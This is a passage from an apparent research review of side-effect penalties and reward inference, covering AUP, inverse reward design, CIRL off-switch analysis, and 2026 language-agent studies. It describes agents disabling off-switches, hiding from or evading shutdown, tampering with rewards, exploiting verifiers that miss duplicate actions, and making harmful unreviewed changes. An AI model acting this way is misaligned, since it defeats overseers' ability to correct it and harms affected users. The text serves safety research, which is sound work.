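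In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. When the designer fitted the reward directly to those measurements, the cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. When the reward instead depended on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse. The classifier often mistook at least one lava cell for the target, and the cautious robot had to work out both what the designer wanted and how the classifier might be wrong.

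### Which mistakes the inference catches

This kind of caution handles some mistakes that an impact penalty doesn't. In the factory's tests, the widget counter always matched the number of widgets. A reward for counter readings and a reward for real widgets would have led to the same behaviour, so a cautious agent allows for the possibility that only the widgets matter. In the worst case, the million points from the cable are worth nothing, so the robot goes back to making widgets.

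Treating the reward as evidence can also mislead an agent. Suppose the robot broke a vase during the tests and the owners failed to notice. An agent that assumes its designers are competent would take the accident as evidence that they don't mind broken vases, whereas an AUP agent would still be penalized for breaking another. Similarly, if a city's engineers approve a reward whose wrong weights produce jerky driving, the agent concludes that they probably like jerky driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't allow for designers who make systematic errors.

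The agent also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a robot that plans for the worst would avoid just as it avoids lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) says such planning aims to keep the variance of the reward low, and the reward for an unfamiliar treasure has high variance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to fixing this.

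The method also depends on which true rewards the agent considers possible. The Lavaland agent considers only weighted sums of the features it can observe. If those features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum would come close to what Alice wants. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) needs only a prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) and a workable way to update it, but an agent can't learn a reward to which its prior gives zero probability. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues say they can't assume that designers can supply a reasonable set of possible rewards, and AUP doesn't require one.

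### Preferences left in the world

The state of Alice's environment, like her reward, is evidence of what she wants. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually been acting in an environment before a robot arrives, so the state of the environment already reflects their preferences. For example, unbroken vases in a room suggest that people have been taking care to walk around them.

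Suppose Alice has two equally short routes across a room, and one of them goes through a vase. The vase has a 50% chance of surviving each crossing if she doesn't care about it, and almost certainly survives if she does. A robot that starts out 50% sure that she cares should be 67% sure if the vase is intact after one crossing, and 97% sure if it is still intact after five.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies this reasoning to every sequence of actions that could have led to the state the robot finds, and looks for the reward that makes this state most probable. It assumes that Alice acts almost at random when little is at stake and nearly always chooses well when a lot is. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus a weighted copy of the reward it was given.

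Shah and colleagues compared this with two impact penalties, a simple one on changes to the features of the starting state and relative reachability. They tried all three, along with an agent that took its reward literally, in five small grid worlds:

| Task | Literal reward | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
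| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train powered, reward mentions it | Succeeds | Succeeds if weak | Succeeds if weak | Succeeds |
| Keep a train powered, reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

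In the train-power tasks, a toy train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a fresh battery. Both penalties treat using up a battery as a side effect, so they discourage the robot from delivering one. The inferring robot sees that one battery is gone and the train is running, and concludes that Alice wants the train to run. It also concludes that she dislikes batteries, because that explanation fits the evidence almost as well. It still delivers the battery, and neither penalty can make the robot do something like this that Alice wanted but forgot to mention.

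The method fails on the last task because Alice's shortest route never passed the vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot does better if it doesn't know where Alice started, because it then considers routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and so learns to avoid it too.

The robot also needs a rough idea of how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes only one or two steps, it learns very little. If it assumes too many, it still learns what to avoid but may miss what she wants done. For example, two apples in a basket after 100 steps would suggest that she doesn't care much for apples. With a wrong guess, the robot generally did about as well as if it had followed its original reward.

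These experiments gave the robot a complete model of how its world works and a hand-written list of relevant features. Shah and colleagues also tuned the balance between the two rewards for every method, which would be harder for designers who don't know the true reward. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these restrictions by learning the features and a model that runs backwards in time. Its agent reproduced particular skills in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single snapshot of an expert at work.

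The state of the world can also be misleading about what people want. We need oxygen in the air, but people didn't put it there, so a robot that looks for the results of human effort wouldn't infer that we want it. The inferred reward also tends to favour keeping things as they are, which can conflict with a task meant to change something.

This evidence helps explain why baselines work. Turner and colleagues note that each baseline makes a different assumption about how people have arranged the world. The starting-state baseline assumes that things are already where people want them. The inaction baseline assumes that people have set up processes that will go well if left alone, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people keep adjusting things in response to the agent. An impact penalty therefore relies on a crude version of Shah and colleagues' insight, because it protects the present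 arrangement without distinguishing the parts people care about from the rest.

### Acting before the correction comes

An agent has to act even while it is unsure what its designers want. *Conservative Agency* treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the agent acts on it, the designers correct it, and the cycle repeats. The goal is to keep total regret low over the whole game, where regret is the difference between how well the agent does by the true reward and the best it could have done. A broken belt is especially harmful because it adds to the regret in every later round.

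*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) turns this idea into a mathematical problem called a delayed specification game. The designers know the true reward, while the agent knows only how probable each possible reward is. At a random time, the designers reveal the true reward in full. Until then, the agent learns nothing more about it and can't affect when they reveal it. Similarly, cooks in an empty restaurant don't know what the first customer will order but can prepare for a range of dishes.

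Once the agent knows the true reward, it should simply follow the best policy for it. Turner and colleagues prove that its expected total, including what it earns before then, splits into two parts:

expected total = average reward before the correction + average optimal value of the state the agent is in when the correction comes

Both parts are discounted, and "average" means averaged over the possible true rewards. Before the correction, the agent must follow the same plan whichever reward is true, so only the average reward matters. Afterwards it can choose a plan to suit the true reward, so the second part is the best result under each possible reward, averaged. An agent that maximizes the total therefore pursues the average reward while staying able to pursue each of the possible true ones.

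The trade-off is simpler if the correction has the same probability p at every step. The agent can then choose its actions by maximising

average reward + p/(1 − p) × average optimal value

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The weight p/(1 − p) is 0.11 if p is 0.1 and 1 if p is 0.5. Designers who expect to make the correction after about ten steps, and know nothing else about the timing, should use 0.1. Problems in which an agent lacks important information are usually very hard to solve, but this result turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

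Suppose the factory's owners want widgets of one colour, and the robot believes there is a 60% chance it is red. The robot can permanently convert the belt to make one red widget per step. Or it can keep the belt adjustable and make red widgets at half speed until the owners reveal the colour, then convert it to that colour.

With γ at 0.9, the converted belt is worth 10 if the owners want red and 0 if they don't, for an average of 6. The adjustable belt is worth 9.5 if they want red and 9 if they don't, for an average of 9.3. The average reward per step is 0.6 for the converted belt and 0.3 for the adjustable one.

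| Chance of correction per step | Weight on optimal value | Score if converted | Score if adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.6 | 9.6 |

The robot should keep the belt adjustable if p is above 1/12, meaning the average wait is less than 12 steps. A weight of 0.11 can matter this much because it multiplies an optimal value, which sums rewards far into the future, while the other term covers only one step.

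The weight plays roughly the same role as the penalty strength λ. The allowance k is then (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5. Turner and colleagues had earlier suggested interpreting λ as the designers' belief about how wrong the reward might be. In the delayed game, the probabilities of the different true rewards represent that belief, and the weight reflects how soon the designers will correct the agent.

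The two parts of the total also separate the good the agent does now from the good it makes possible later. If every state leaves the same options, the agent should just pursue the average reward. If the average reward is the same in every state, the first part is constant and the agent should only keep its options open, so it may do nothing useful until the correction arrives. A cautious agent is therefore useful before the correction only if the evidence about the true reward favours some outcomes over others.

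### Where the match with AUP fails

Turner and colleagues also rewrite the solution so that it resembles an impact penalty. The agent maximises

average reward − p/(1 − p) × (average optimal value under a default policy − average optimal value now)

The default policy could be to do nothing. AUP has much the same form, but it uses the primary reward instead of the average reward and the auxiliary goals instead of the possible true rewards. These substitutions can change what the agent does.

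The average reward may differ from the reward the designers specified. Suppose the owners gave the robot one point for each red widget, and the robot took this literally. Its reward per step would be 1 on the converted belt and 0.5 on the adjustable one, instead of 0.6 and 0.3. With the correct weight for p = 0.1, the converted belt would score 1.67 and the adjustable one 1.53. The robot would make the permanent change, although by the theorem it should wait. Inverse reward design could supply a better average, but a standard AUP agent doesn't calculate one.

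The theorem's formula also rewards the agent for gaining options, which AUP penalises. If the factory robot installs a second production line, or hides so that nobody can switch it off, its optimal value rises for most possible rewards. The bracket in the formula above then becomes negative, and the robot earns a bonus. This looks harmless in the delayed game because the designers always deliver the correction, whatever the agent has done. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might use its extra power to prevent the correction, or travel so far away that nobody can easily reach it. AUP's penalty on gains is meant to address this problem, so the theorem is a poor guide to how AUP should treat gains.

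The baseline doesn't matter in the theorem either. The agent can't affect what would have happened under the default policy, so subtracting the value of that outcome doesn't change which plan is best. But AUP's stepwise baseline and its equal treatment of losses and gains do affect behaviour, and the theorem doesn't justify either. Turner and colleagues say they haven't derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game, though they did score AUP agents by its standard. The closest match is Krakovna and colleagues' method of rewarding an agent for remaining able to complete future tasks. It is approximately the special case in which each possible true reward is for reaching one particular state, and all of these rewards are equally likely.

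Turner and colleagues also admit that designers would struggle to specify how likely each reward is to be the true one. They hope that existing penalties produce reasonable behaviour under many such probabilities, but leave it to others to prove this. They simplify the timing of corrections as well. Real owners are more likely to correct a robot after they see spilled paint, and the new reward they give it is likely to be imperfect too.

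### Whether a good inferrer needs a penalty

If an agent can work out what its designers want, a separate penalty may seem pointless. The agent would avoid vases and charge the train's battery because it knew that people care about both. A contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* says that someone who had already solved the alignment problem would probably use an impact measure in the solution, but that solving the problem of impact separately doesn't seem to bring the rest any closer.

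Krakovna conceded on AXRP that if an impact measure has to include human preferences, it may be no easier to build than an agent that learns those preferences. She tentatively suggested that a separate penalty might still be easier to interpret, because people could see which part of the reward is supposed to keep the impact low.

A stronger reply is that the inference may go wrong. Suppose Rob's prior gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance that Alice hates lava. There was no lava in training, so her reward doesn't change this. If Rob plans for the worst of 100 sampled rewards, there is about a 90% chance that none of them penalises lava, in which case Rob walks into it. AUP would still penalise an agent with the same belief about Alice for destroying itself, because the agent couldn't pursue its auxiliary goals afterwards.

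Mistaken inference also affects whether an agent lets people switch it off. The usual argument that an agent will allow this comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the agent tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is, and learns about it from what the person does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that such an agent treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this argument can fail if the agent's model of human rewards contains a mistake.

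In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a number θ, which only the human knows and which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the agent's reward formula.

| θ | True value of the risky action | Value according to the faulty formula | Value of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
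| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty agent believes that the risky action is better for either value of θ, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice. A faulty formula and a θ of 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9. The total is therefore at most −0.6, so on average the human does worse than if nobody had built the agent, whatever instructions they give.

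An off-switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey. The faulty agent expects at least 2 points from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it continues. If the programmers make the agent shut down on command, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent disobeys. This gives 1 point when the formula is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.9.

That works only if the agent can't avoid the switch. In another version, the faulty agent takes a route on which nobody can give the shutdown command. Rewarding it for shutting down by as much as it expected to get otherwise doesn't reliably solve this. The agent will still avoid the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, perhaps because it can reuse the parts. Carey says that an incorrect prior causes the same problems, and recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify separately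 from everything else.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent does shut down when it should. The agent must be able to control the shutdown and must have all the relevant information the human has, and the human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. Under these conditions the agent could have worked out for itself that it should shut down, so the result is of little help to designers who want a switch in case the agent is mistaken.

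Turner and colleagues see this as an advantage of AUP, which can encourage an agent to accept shutdown without a correct model of human rewards. Neither a sign error in the primary reward nor a wrong belief about θ changes the penalty. But the penalty must still be large enough to deter the agent. With θ equally likely to be 0 or 1, Carey's faulty agent expects 28 points from the risky action, while the penalty in the earlier example of a robot hiding from shutdown was only about 4.7. The designers would need to cap the reward or raise λ. They could also make a sign error in the penalty, which would reward the agent for large changes, though a short formula is easier to check than a complete model of what people want.

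Nayebi proves a more general limit for environments where the agent can either shut down for a reward of 0 forever or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. No single reward can make an agent that maximises it meet all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every such environment. The result also applies to a reward with an impact penalty subtracted, because that is still a single reward. Because of this limit, Nayebi scores safety separately and ranks it above the task.

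*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out that a very capable AI might know what its designers wanted and still not do it, because it is maximising something else. Inverse reward design avoids this by having the agent maximise the reward it infers, but any error in the inference then becomes an error in the agent's goal. Slightly wrong auxiliary goals are probably less dangerous, because the agent uses them only to measure change and doesn't try to achieve them.

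Inference and a penalty seem more useful together than alone. In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, each succeeded on tasks where the other failed. A combined agent might handle all the tasks, but its penalty would have to be fairly weak, because a strong one stopped the robot from picking up the battery even when the reward included the train.

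## What penalised agents did in experiments

A penalised agent can fail its designers by doing damage or by doing nothing. To be informative, an experiment needs to measure both how often the agent finished its task and how often it avoided damage. The first tests of AUP, published in 2019 and 2020, used small learning agents in simulated worlds and penalised change in general. Two studies from 2026 used language models and penalised only harms that the designers could list.

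### Five grid worlds

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five tiny worlds made of squares, where the agent can move in four directions or stand still. An episode lasts at most 20 steps. In four of the worlds the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, and in the other it earns 1 point for rescuing a vase. Each world allows one kind of damage that the reward doesn't mention:

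- **Crate:** the direct route pushes a crate into a corner, and nobody can get it out again.
- **Person:** the direct route runs into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Off-switch:** the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables its off-switch.
- **Vase:** the agent can put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, where it will break.
- **Pallet:** the agent can stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

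The team scored each run as the reward minus a hidden deduction of 2 points for damage. An agent scores 1 if it finishes the task without doing the damage, 0 if it stays idle, and −1 if it finishes but does the damage. Only the first of these beats staying idle.

The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome in each world. The forecasting agents predicted the next few steps before acting, using the method described earlier for delayed effects.

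| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP looking one step ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
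| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Without a penalty, the agent finished the task in all five worlds but avoided damage in only two. AUP with forecasts avoided damage in all five and finished the task in four. In the off-switch world, an agent can reach the goal in time only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

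The two failures in the vase world are the offsetting described earlier. Both agents earned the full primary reward, but the vase still broke.

The failures come from particular design choices, such as the baseline or a penalty on losses alone. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, though they didn't run that version. The comparison is therefore better evidence for using the stepwise baseline and penalising gains than for using auxiliary goals instead of reachable states.

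For each trial, the team drew 30 random auxiliary goals, each a reward function that gave every state an arbitrary number between 0 and 1. Even five were enough for good results. If the values of different goals rose and fell independently, one would expect to need an enormous number of draws to find a goal that happened to resemble "don't wedge the crate". Turner and colleagues take the result as support for their view that damage tends to affect many goals at once. It is reasonable support for worlds as small as these. The off-switch world has only about 19 states, according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a blog post about the experiments.

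### How strong the penalty could be

In the crate world, damage returned when the penalty strength λ became small. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished a task that required it to reach a goal square. This upper limit comes from the way the episodes end. Once the agent reaches the goal, the episode is over and the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty reaches its ceiling of λ:

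reward for finishing = 1 − λ

At the default λ of 0.67, finishing yields 0.33 and standing still yields 0. At a λ of 1.2, finishing yields −0.2, so the agent stands still. The agent is penalised because its own activity ends, however carefully it has worked. A factory robot would receive the same penalty if its owners switched it off after each order.

The limit also rules out the simplest version of AUP, which looks only one step ahead. No single value of λ lets it pass all five tests, because it leaves the off-switch alone only when λ is above 1, and at those values it never reaches a goal square.

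Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the agent becomes useful. This would have worked in the crate world, where the agent was both useful and careful at the default strength. But a wedged crate in a simulation does no real harm, so the team could safely test the penalty strengths at which damage returned.

All five worlds also test the same kind of error, in which the primary reward was for the right goal but left something out. In theory, the case for a penalty is strongest for this kind of error. None of the worlds rewarded the wrong target or gave a huge score to an absurd outcome, so the results give no direct evidence about a robot that can touch a loose cable and register a million widgets.

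### A thousand possible true rewards

The hidden deduction in those tests was based on damage the team already had in mind. In their 2022 work on the delayed specification game, Turner and colleagues asked how AUP would do if the true reward were something else entirely. They reused the crate and person worlds and revealed the true reward after ten steps. Each agent's score was the true reward it had earned by then plus the optimal value afterwards.

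The experiment compared an AUP agent with an agent that had no penalty, using 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards. Neither agent knew these rewards before the correction. The experiment also used the reward from the original tests (1 point for being at the goal, −2 for the damage) and its exact opposite. The figures below are the AUP agent's score minus the other agent's.

| True reward | Crate world | Person world |
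|---|---|---|
| Random: cases in which AUP scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random: average difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Reach the goal and avoid the damage | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The figure of 493 means that in the person world, AUP was no more likely than not to help with a randomly chosen true reward. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads would differ from 500 by at least 7 more often than not. The average is still positive because AUP occasionally gained a lot. Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the two worlds differ.

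The result weakens the claim that preserving the ability to pursue random goals will usually preserve the ability to pursue the right one. In the person world, the penalty made little difference to the typical random goal but a large difference when the true reward counted the person's safety, which is the kind of case people care about. At this discount factor, a deduction of 2 points at every step adds up to 500, so AUP's advantage of 495 is close to the full loss from the damage.

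In the last row of the table, the AUP agent lost only 2 and 20 points under the opposite reward, mainly because it hadn't yet done the "damage" that this reward favours. This is also encouraging, since an agent that preserves its options should be able to switch to almost any goal, even one that contradicts its present task.

These scores depend little on the good an agent does before the correction. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the first ten steps contribute about 10 points at most, while the rest can contribute about 240. An agent could do nothing useful for ten steps and still score well if it left the right options open. The test is therefore better evidence for the weaker claim that AUP keeps a mistake correctable than for the claim that AUP does the intended good while the reward is wrong.

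### SafeLife

Five random goals may be enough for a world with 19 states but far too few for a larger one. If AUP worked only by keeping track of which states the agent could reach, it would need a huge number of auxiliary goals in a world with billions of states. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife using a single auxiliary goal.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells, depending on the task. The levels also contain fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 points.

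A random number for every state would be hopeless as an auxiliary goal here, because the agent could never learn how well it could pursue such a goal. The team had the agent construct one from experience:

1. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random and records what it sees.
2. A neural network learns to compress each recorded image into a single number from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
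3. For the next million steps, another network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the game's reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody tells the agent that green patterns matter or decides what the single number should represent. The table compares the agent's result with that of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

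| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

AUP reduced damage in all four tasks and lost reward in only one. That loss is worrying because the task has many green cells, which give the agent more to break. AUP earned less reward there than either of the two unpenalised agents tested, and its episodes lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for the unpenalised agent in the table.

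The best-looking figure, 28%, comes from the task on which the team tuned its settings. In a second set of runs on that task, AUP earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half the side effects. This is still a good result, but it shows how much the benefit can vary between sets of runs.

An agent with a simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from the starting state, did less damage than the AUP agent when removing red cells and when building among many green cells, but it earned less reward in both tasks. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing. Turner and colleagues attribute part of AUP's advantage to how it treats reversible changes. An agent can move a crate and put it back later, so AUP penalises the move only slightly, while the simpler penalty counts every changed cell.

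### More penalty, less work

The second set of SafeLife runs also varied the final penalty strength. The last column shows the side-effect score divided by the reward, a rough measure of how carefully the agent worked.

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
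| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

A weak penalty nearly halved the damage with almost no loss of reward. A stronger penalty reduced the damage further, but only because the agent did less work. The agent caused more damage per point of reward at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.1. At λ = 5 it did nothing, yet designers who looked only at the side-effect score would choose that setting.

In SafeLife, adding auxiliary goals made the results worse. With two goals, the agent earned 29.6 points and had a side-effect score of 2.42, both slightly worse than with one. With four, its reward fell to 9.6 and its side-effect score rose to 3.77. With eight, it earned almost nothing. In the grid worlds, additional goals had reduced damage without harming the task. The SafeLife result surprised Turner and colleagues, who call for better tools to interpret what the network in step 3 had learned. If AUP works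 because most goals lose value together, four goals should work at least as well as one, so either the agent learned the extra goals badly or the explanation is incomplete.

The main tests also used the same levels for training and evaluation. When every episode took place in a new level, the standard version of AUP earned 26.1 points, compared with 32.1 for the unpenalised agent. A version that compressed each image into 16 numbers earned 32.0, with about 22% fewer side effects. This reduction is useful but much smaller than those on familiar levels.

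These figures exclude the damage an agent does while it is learning. AUP's agent trained without any penalty for its first 1.1 million steps, and Turner and colleagues warn that it can still make damaging mistakes during training. Training a real robot this way would require a simulator or another safeguard.

*Attainable Utility Preservation* expresses optimism that AUP could largely solve the problem of side effects for AI less capable than people. A note added in June 2021 narrows the claim. According to the note, AUP should handle much of the problem when an agent physically interacts with nearby objects, because damaging them changes what the agent can do. Its prediction for distant effects is less optimistic, since an agent may harm people on the other side of the world without changing its own ability to pursue anything.

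### Task checks that miss damage

Many language-model agents are in this second position. They change files, accounts and records that matter mainly to other people. The damage is also harder to measure, because the automatic checks of an agent's success don't always cover it. Developers use the same checks as rewards in training, so the reward can also leave out this damage.

In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) looked for such gaps in two benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, and in WorkArena, they fill in forms and order items in business software. Abrich started with runs that did the task correctly, added a mistake to each, and confirmed separately what had changed before running the benchmark's verifier.

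In one AppWorld task, an agent must request payment from each coworker who still owes money for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the benchmark still passed the run. Its tests check each new request against the amount its recipient owes, but they don't check the number of requests.

Across 48 AppWorld tasks, Abrich confirmed six duplicates that passed, all from two groups of closely related tasks. In three other groups, where the repetition also changed stored data, the tests caught it. WorkArena checks for changes to fields the task didn't mention, but the record of such a change usually disappears when the agent submits the form. When the check ran once after submission, all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field passed. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result.

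The checks were much better at detecting unfinished work. They rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already held the right value. One would expect this contrast from checks written to measure success, but it also partly reflects Abrich's choice of mistakes, which he designed after reading the checks' code.

Three published training methods use a task set that includes the payment task, and all three would give the duplicate run full reward. Such training would neither teach an agent to send duplicates nor discourage it from doing so, because the correct run earns the same reward. Abrich didn't train an agent to test this. In older AppWorld runs by ordinary agents, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same call twice. All 29 failed the benchmark's tests, so there is no evidence that any got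 undeserved credit.

The immediate repairs were simple. A rule that counted new records rejected all six duplicates and accepted the correct runs. But the rule covers only one kind of damage. In an earlier run, the agent had started playing music that nobody asked for, and that run passed both the original and the repaired tests. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking automated actions, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but he has published the code and evidence.

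### Penalising what a rule can detect

If designers can reliably detect a bad action, they can penalise it directly. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models with a reward for completing the task and a separate penalty for breaking listed rules. For example, an agent should check a precondition before acting, and it shouldn't repeat a request that someone has just refused. A simple program applies the penalty to the particular action that broke a rule and gives a small credit for following a rule.

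An agent can learn from the penalty even when it never completes the task. In the training method Li and Shi used, a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between the scores. If every attempt fails, a reward for success gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing. A penalty lowers the scores of any failed attempts that also delete important files, which gives the model a difference to learn from.

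Li and Shi trained a small model on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and penalised destructive commands. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

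The penalty cut harmful actions nearly sixfold without making the agent inactive. The difference in completed tasks between the agents with and without the penalty was within the variation between training runs. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would hinder an agent that usually succeeds, as Li and Shi acknowledge. In easier simulated tasks from system administration and customer service, their full method kept success high and eliminated nearly all rule-breaking.

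Li and Shi also tried the penalty without any reward for completing the task. Success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid forbidden actions is to take no action. This "inaction trap" in language models is similar to what happened in SafeLife, where an agent stopped moving. Li and Shi recommend penalising specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. Their method also relied on a few scripted demonstrations of good behaviour, which made the model more likely to try the compliant route.

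People had to write every rule by hand. Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agents make phone calls for customers. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction. The results would be considerably more convincing if independent researchers replicated them with a more capable model.

### Penalising harmful favours

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty on language-model agents that share a codebase. One agent needs a change to a file that a second agent owns. A reviewer should handle such changes but isn't available, so the owner may make the change as a favour. In the tasks used to test the penalty, the obvious change would break an absent third team's software, but a safer change that meets the first agent's need is always possible.

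In one condition, the agents lost points for favours that harmed the absent team and received repeated messages about the harm. The experiment applied this penalty through the scoring and instructions, without retraining the model. In two other conditions, the agents lost no points but received automatic reports of the errors their changes had caused. One report listed the files the agents had recently edited, and the other identified the exact change responsible. Each condition covered 200 tasks. The last two columns combine the study's figures to give shares of all tasks.

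| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks with a harmless favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Report listing edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21.0% | 61.5% |
| Report identifying the cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18.0% | 69.0% |

With the penalty, the share of tasks with a harmful favour fell by half, while the share with a harmless favour rose by ten percentage points. The total number of favours fell, and the success rate of the agents that needed help fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Even the harmless favours skipped the review that the designers had intended.

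Individual tasks show both effects. In one, an agent needed to process up to 1,000 items at a time, but a shared setting limited every service to 100. Without the penalty, the owner raised the limit for every service, which did harm. With the penalty, the owner added a separate setting for the service that needed it. In another task, the owner solved the problem harmlessly even without the penalty, by extending the storage period for a single set of records. With the penalty, it said it had no objection to the same change but didn't make it, and the other agent kept asking an administrator who never answered.

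The reports did better than the penalty overall. The report that identified the cause led to about as few harmful favours as the penalty did, and many more harmless ones. Information about what had gone wrong seems to have helped the agents choose a better change, whereas the penalty also gave them a reason not to help. The comparison involved only one model and 20 task sequences per condition, so the exact differences are uncertain. All the methods depended on hidden tests that could detect harm to the absent team. Designers who don't know whom an agent might harm couldn't apply the penalty or write the report.

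### Listed harms and change in general

The two 2026 experiments therefore tested penalties on harms that somebody had already identified. AUP has the more ambitious aim of preventing harms that nobody thought to list. The grid-world and SafeLife experiments tested this kind of penalty, but on much simpler agents. Success with one kind doesn't establish that the other would work.

A general penalty might work well for the AppWorld duplicate. Suppose the task is worth 1 point and the agent loses c points for each payment request, whether or not anyone wanted the payment. The correct run scores 1 − 3c and the run with the duplicate scores 1 − 4c. Any positive c gives the agent a reason to avoid the duplicate, and the agent still gains by doing the task as long as c is below 1/3. The designers don't have to anticipate duplicate payments specifically. But if a task required 50 requests, c would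 have to be below 1/50, so a penalty that works for one task may stop the agent from doing another.

The shared limit on items is a harder case. The harmful change replaces one number in one file, while the harmless change adds a new setting and makes another service use it. A penalty on the amount of altered code would therefore favour the harmful change. AUP might not help either, because breaking the absent team's software does not necessarily reduce what either agent could achieve. The 2021 note anticipated this problem of distant effects. The designers would need auxiliary goals that depend on the absent team's software, so they would have to know that the team exists.

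Abrich suggests an approach between the two. A program could compare everything the agent changed with the changes the task called for, and the reward could penalise any difference. The designers would have to describe the right result but not every wrong one. This suits payment requests and forms, where people can often specify the result in full, better than open-ended work. Even in ordinary software, some records, such as timestamps, change harmlessly, and a task may have several acceptable results.

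### Written rules and trained restraint

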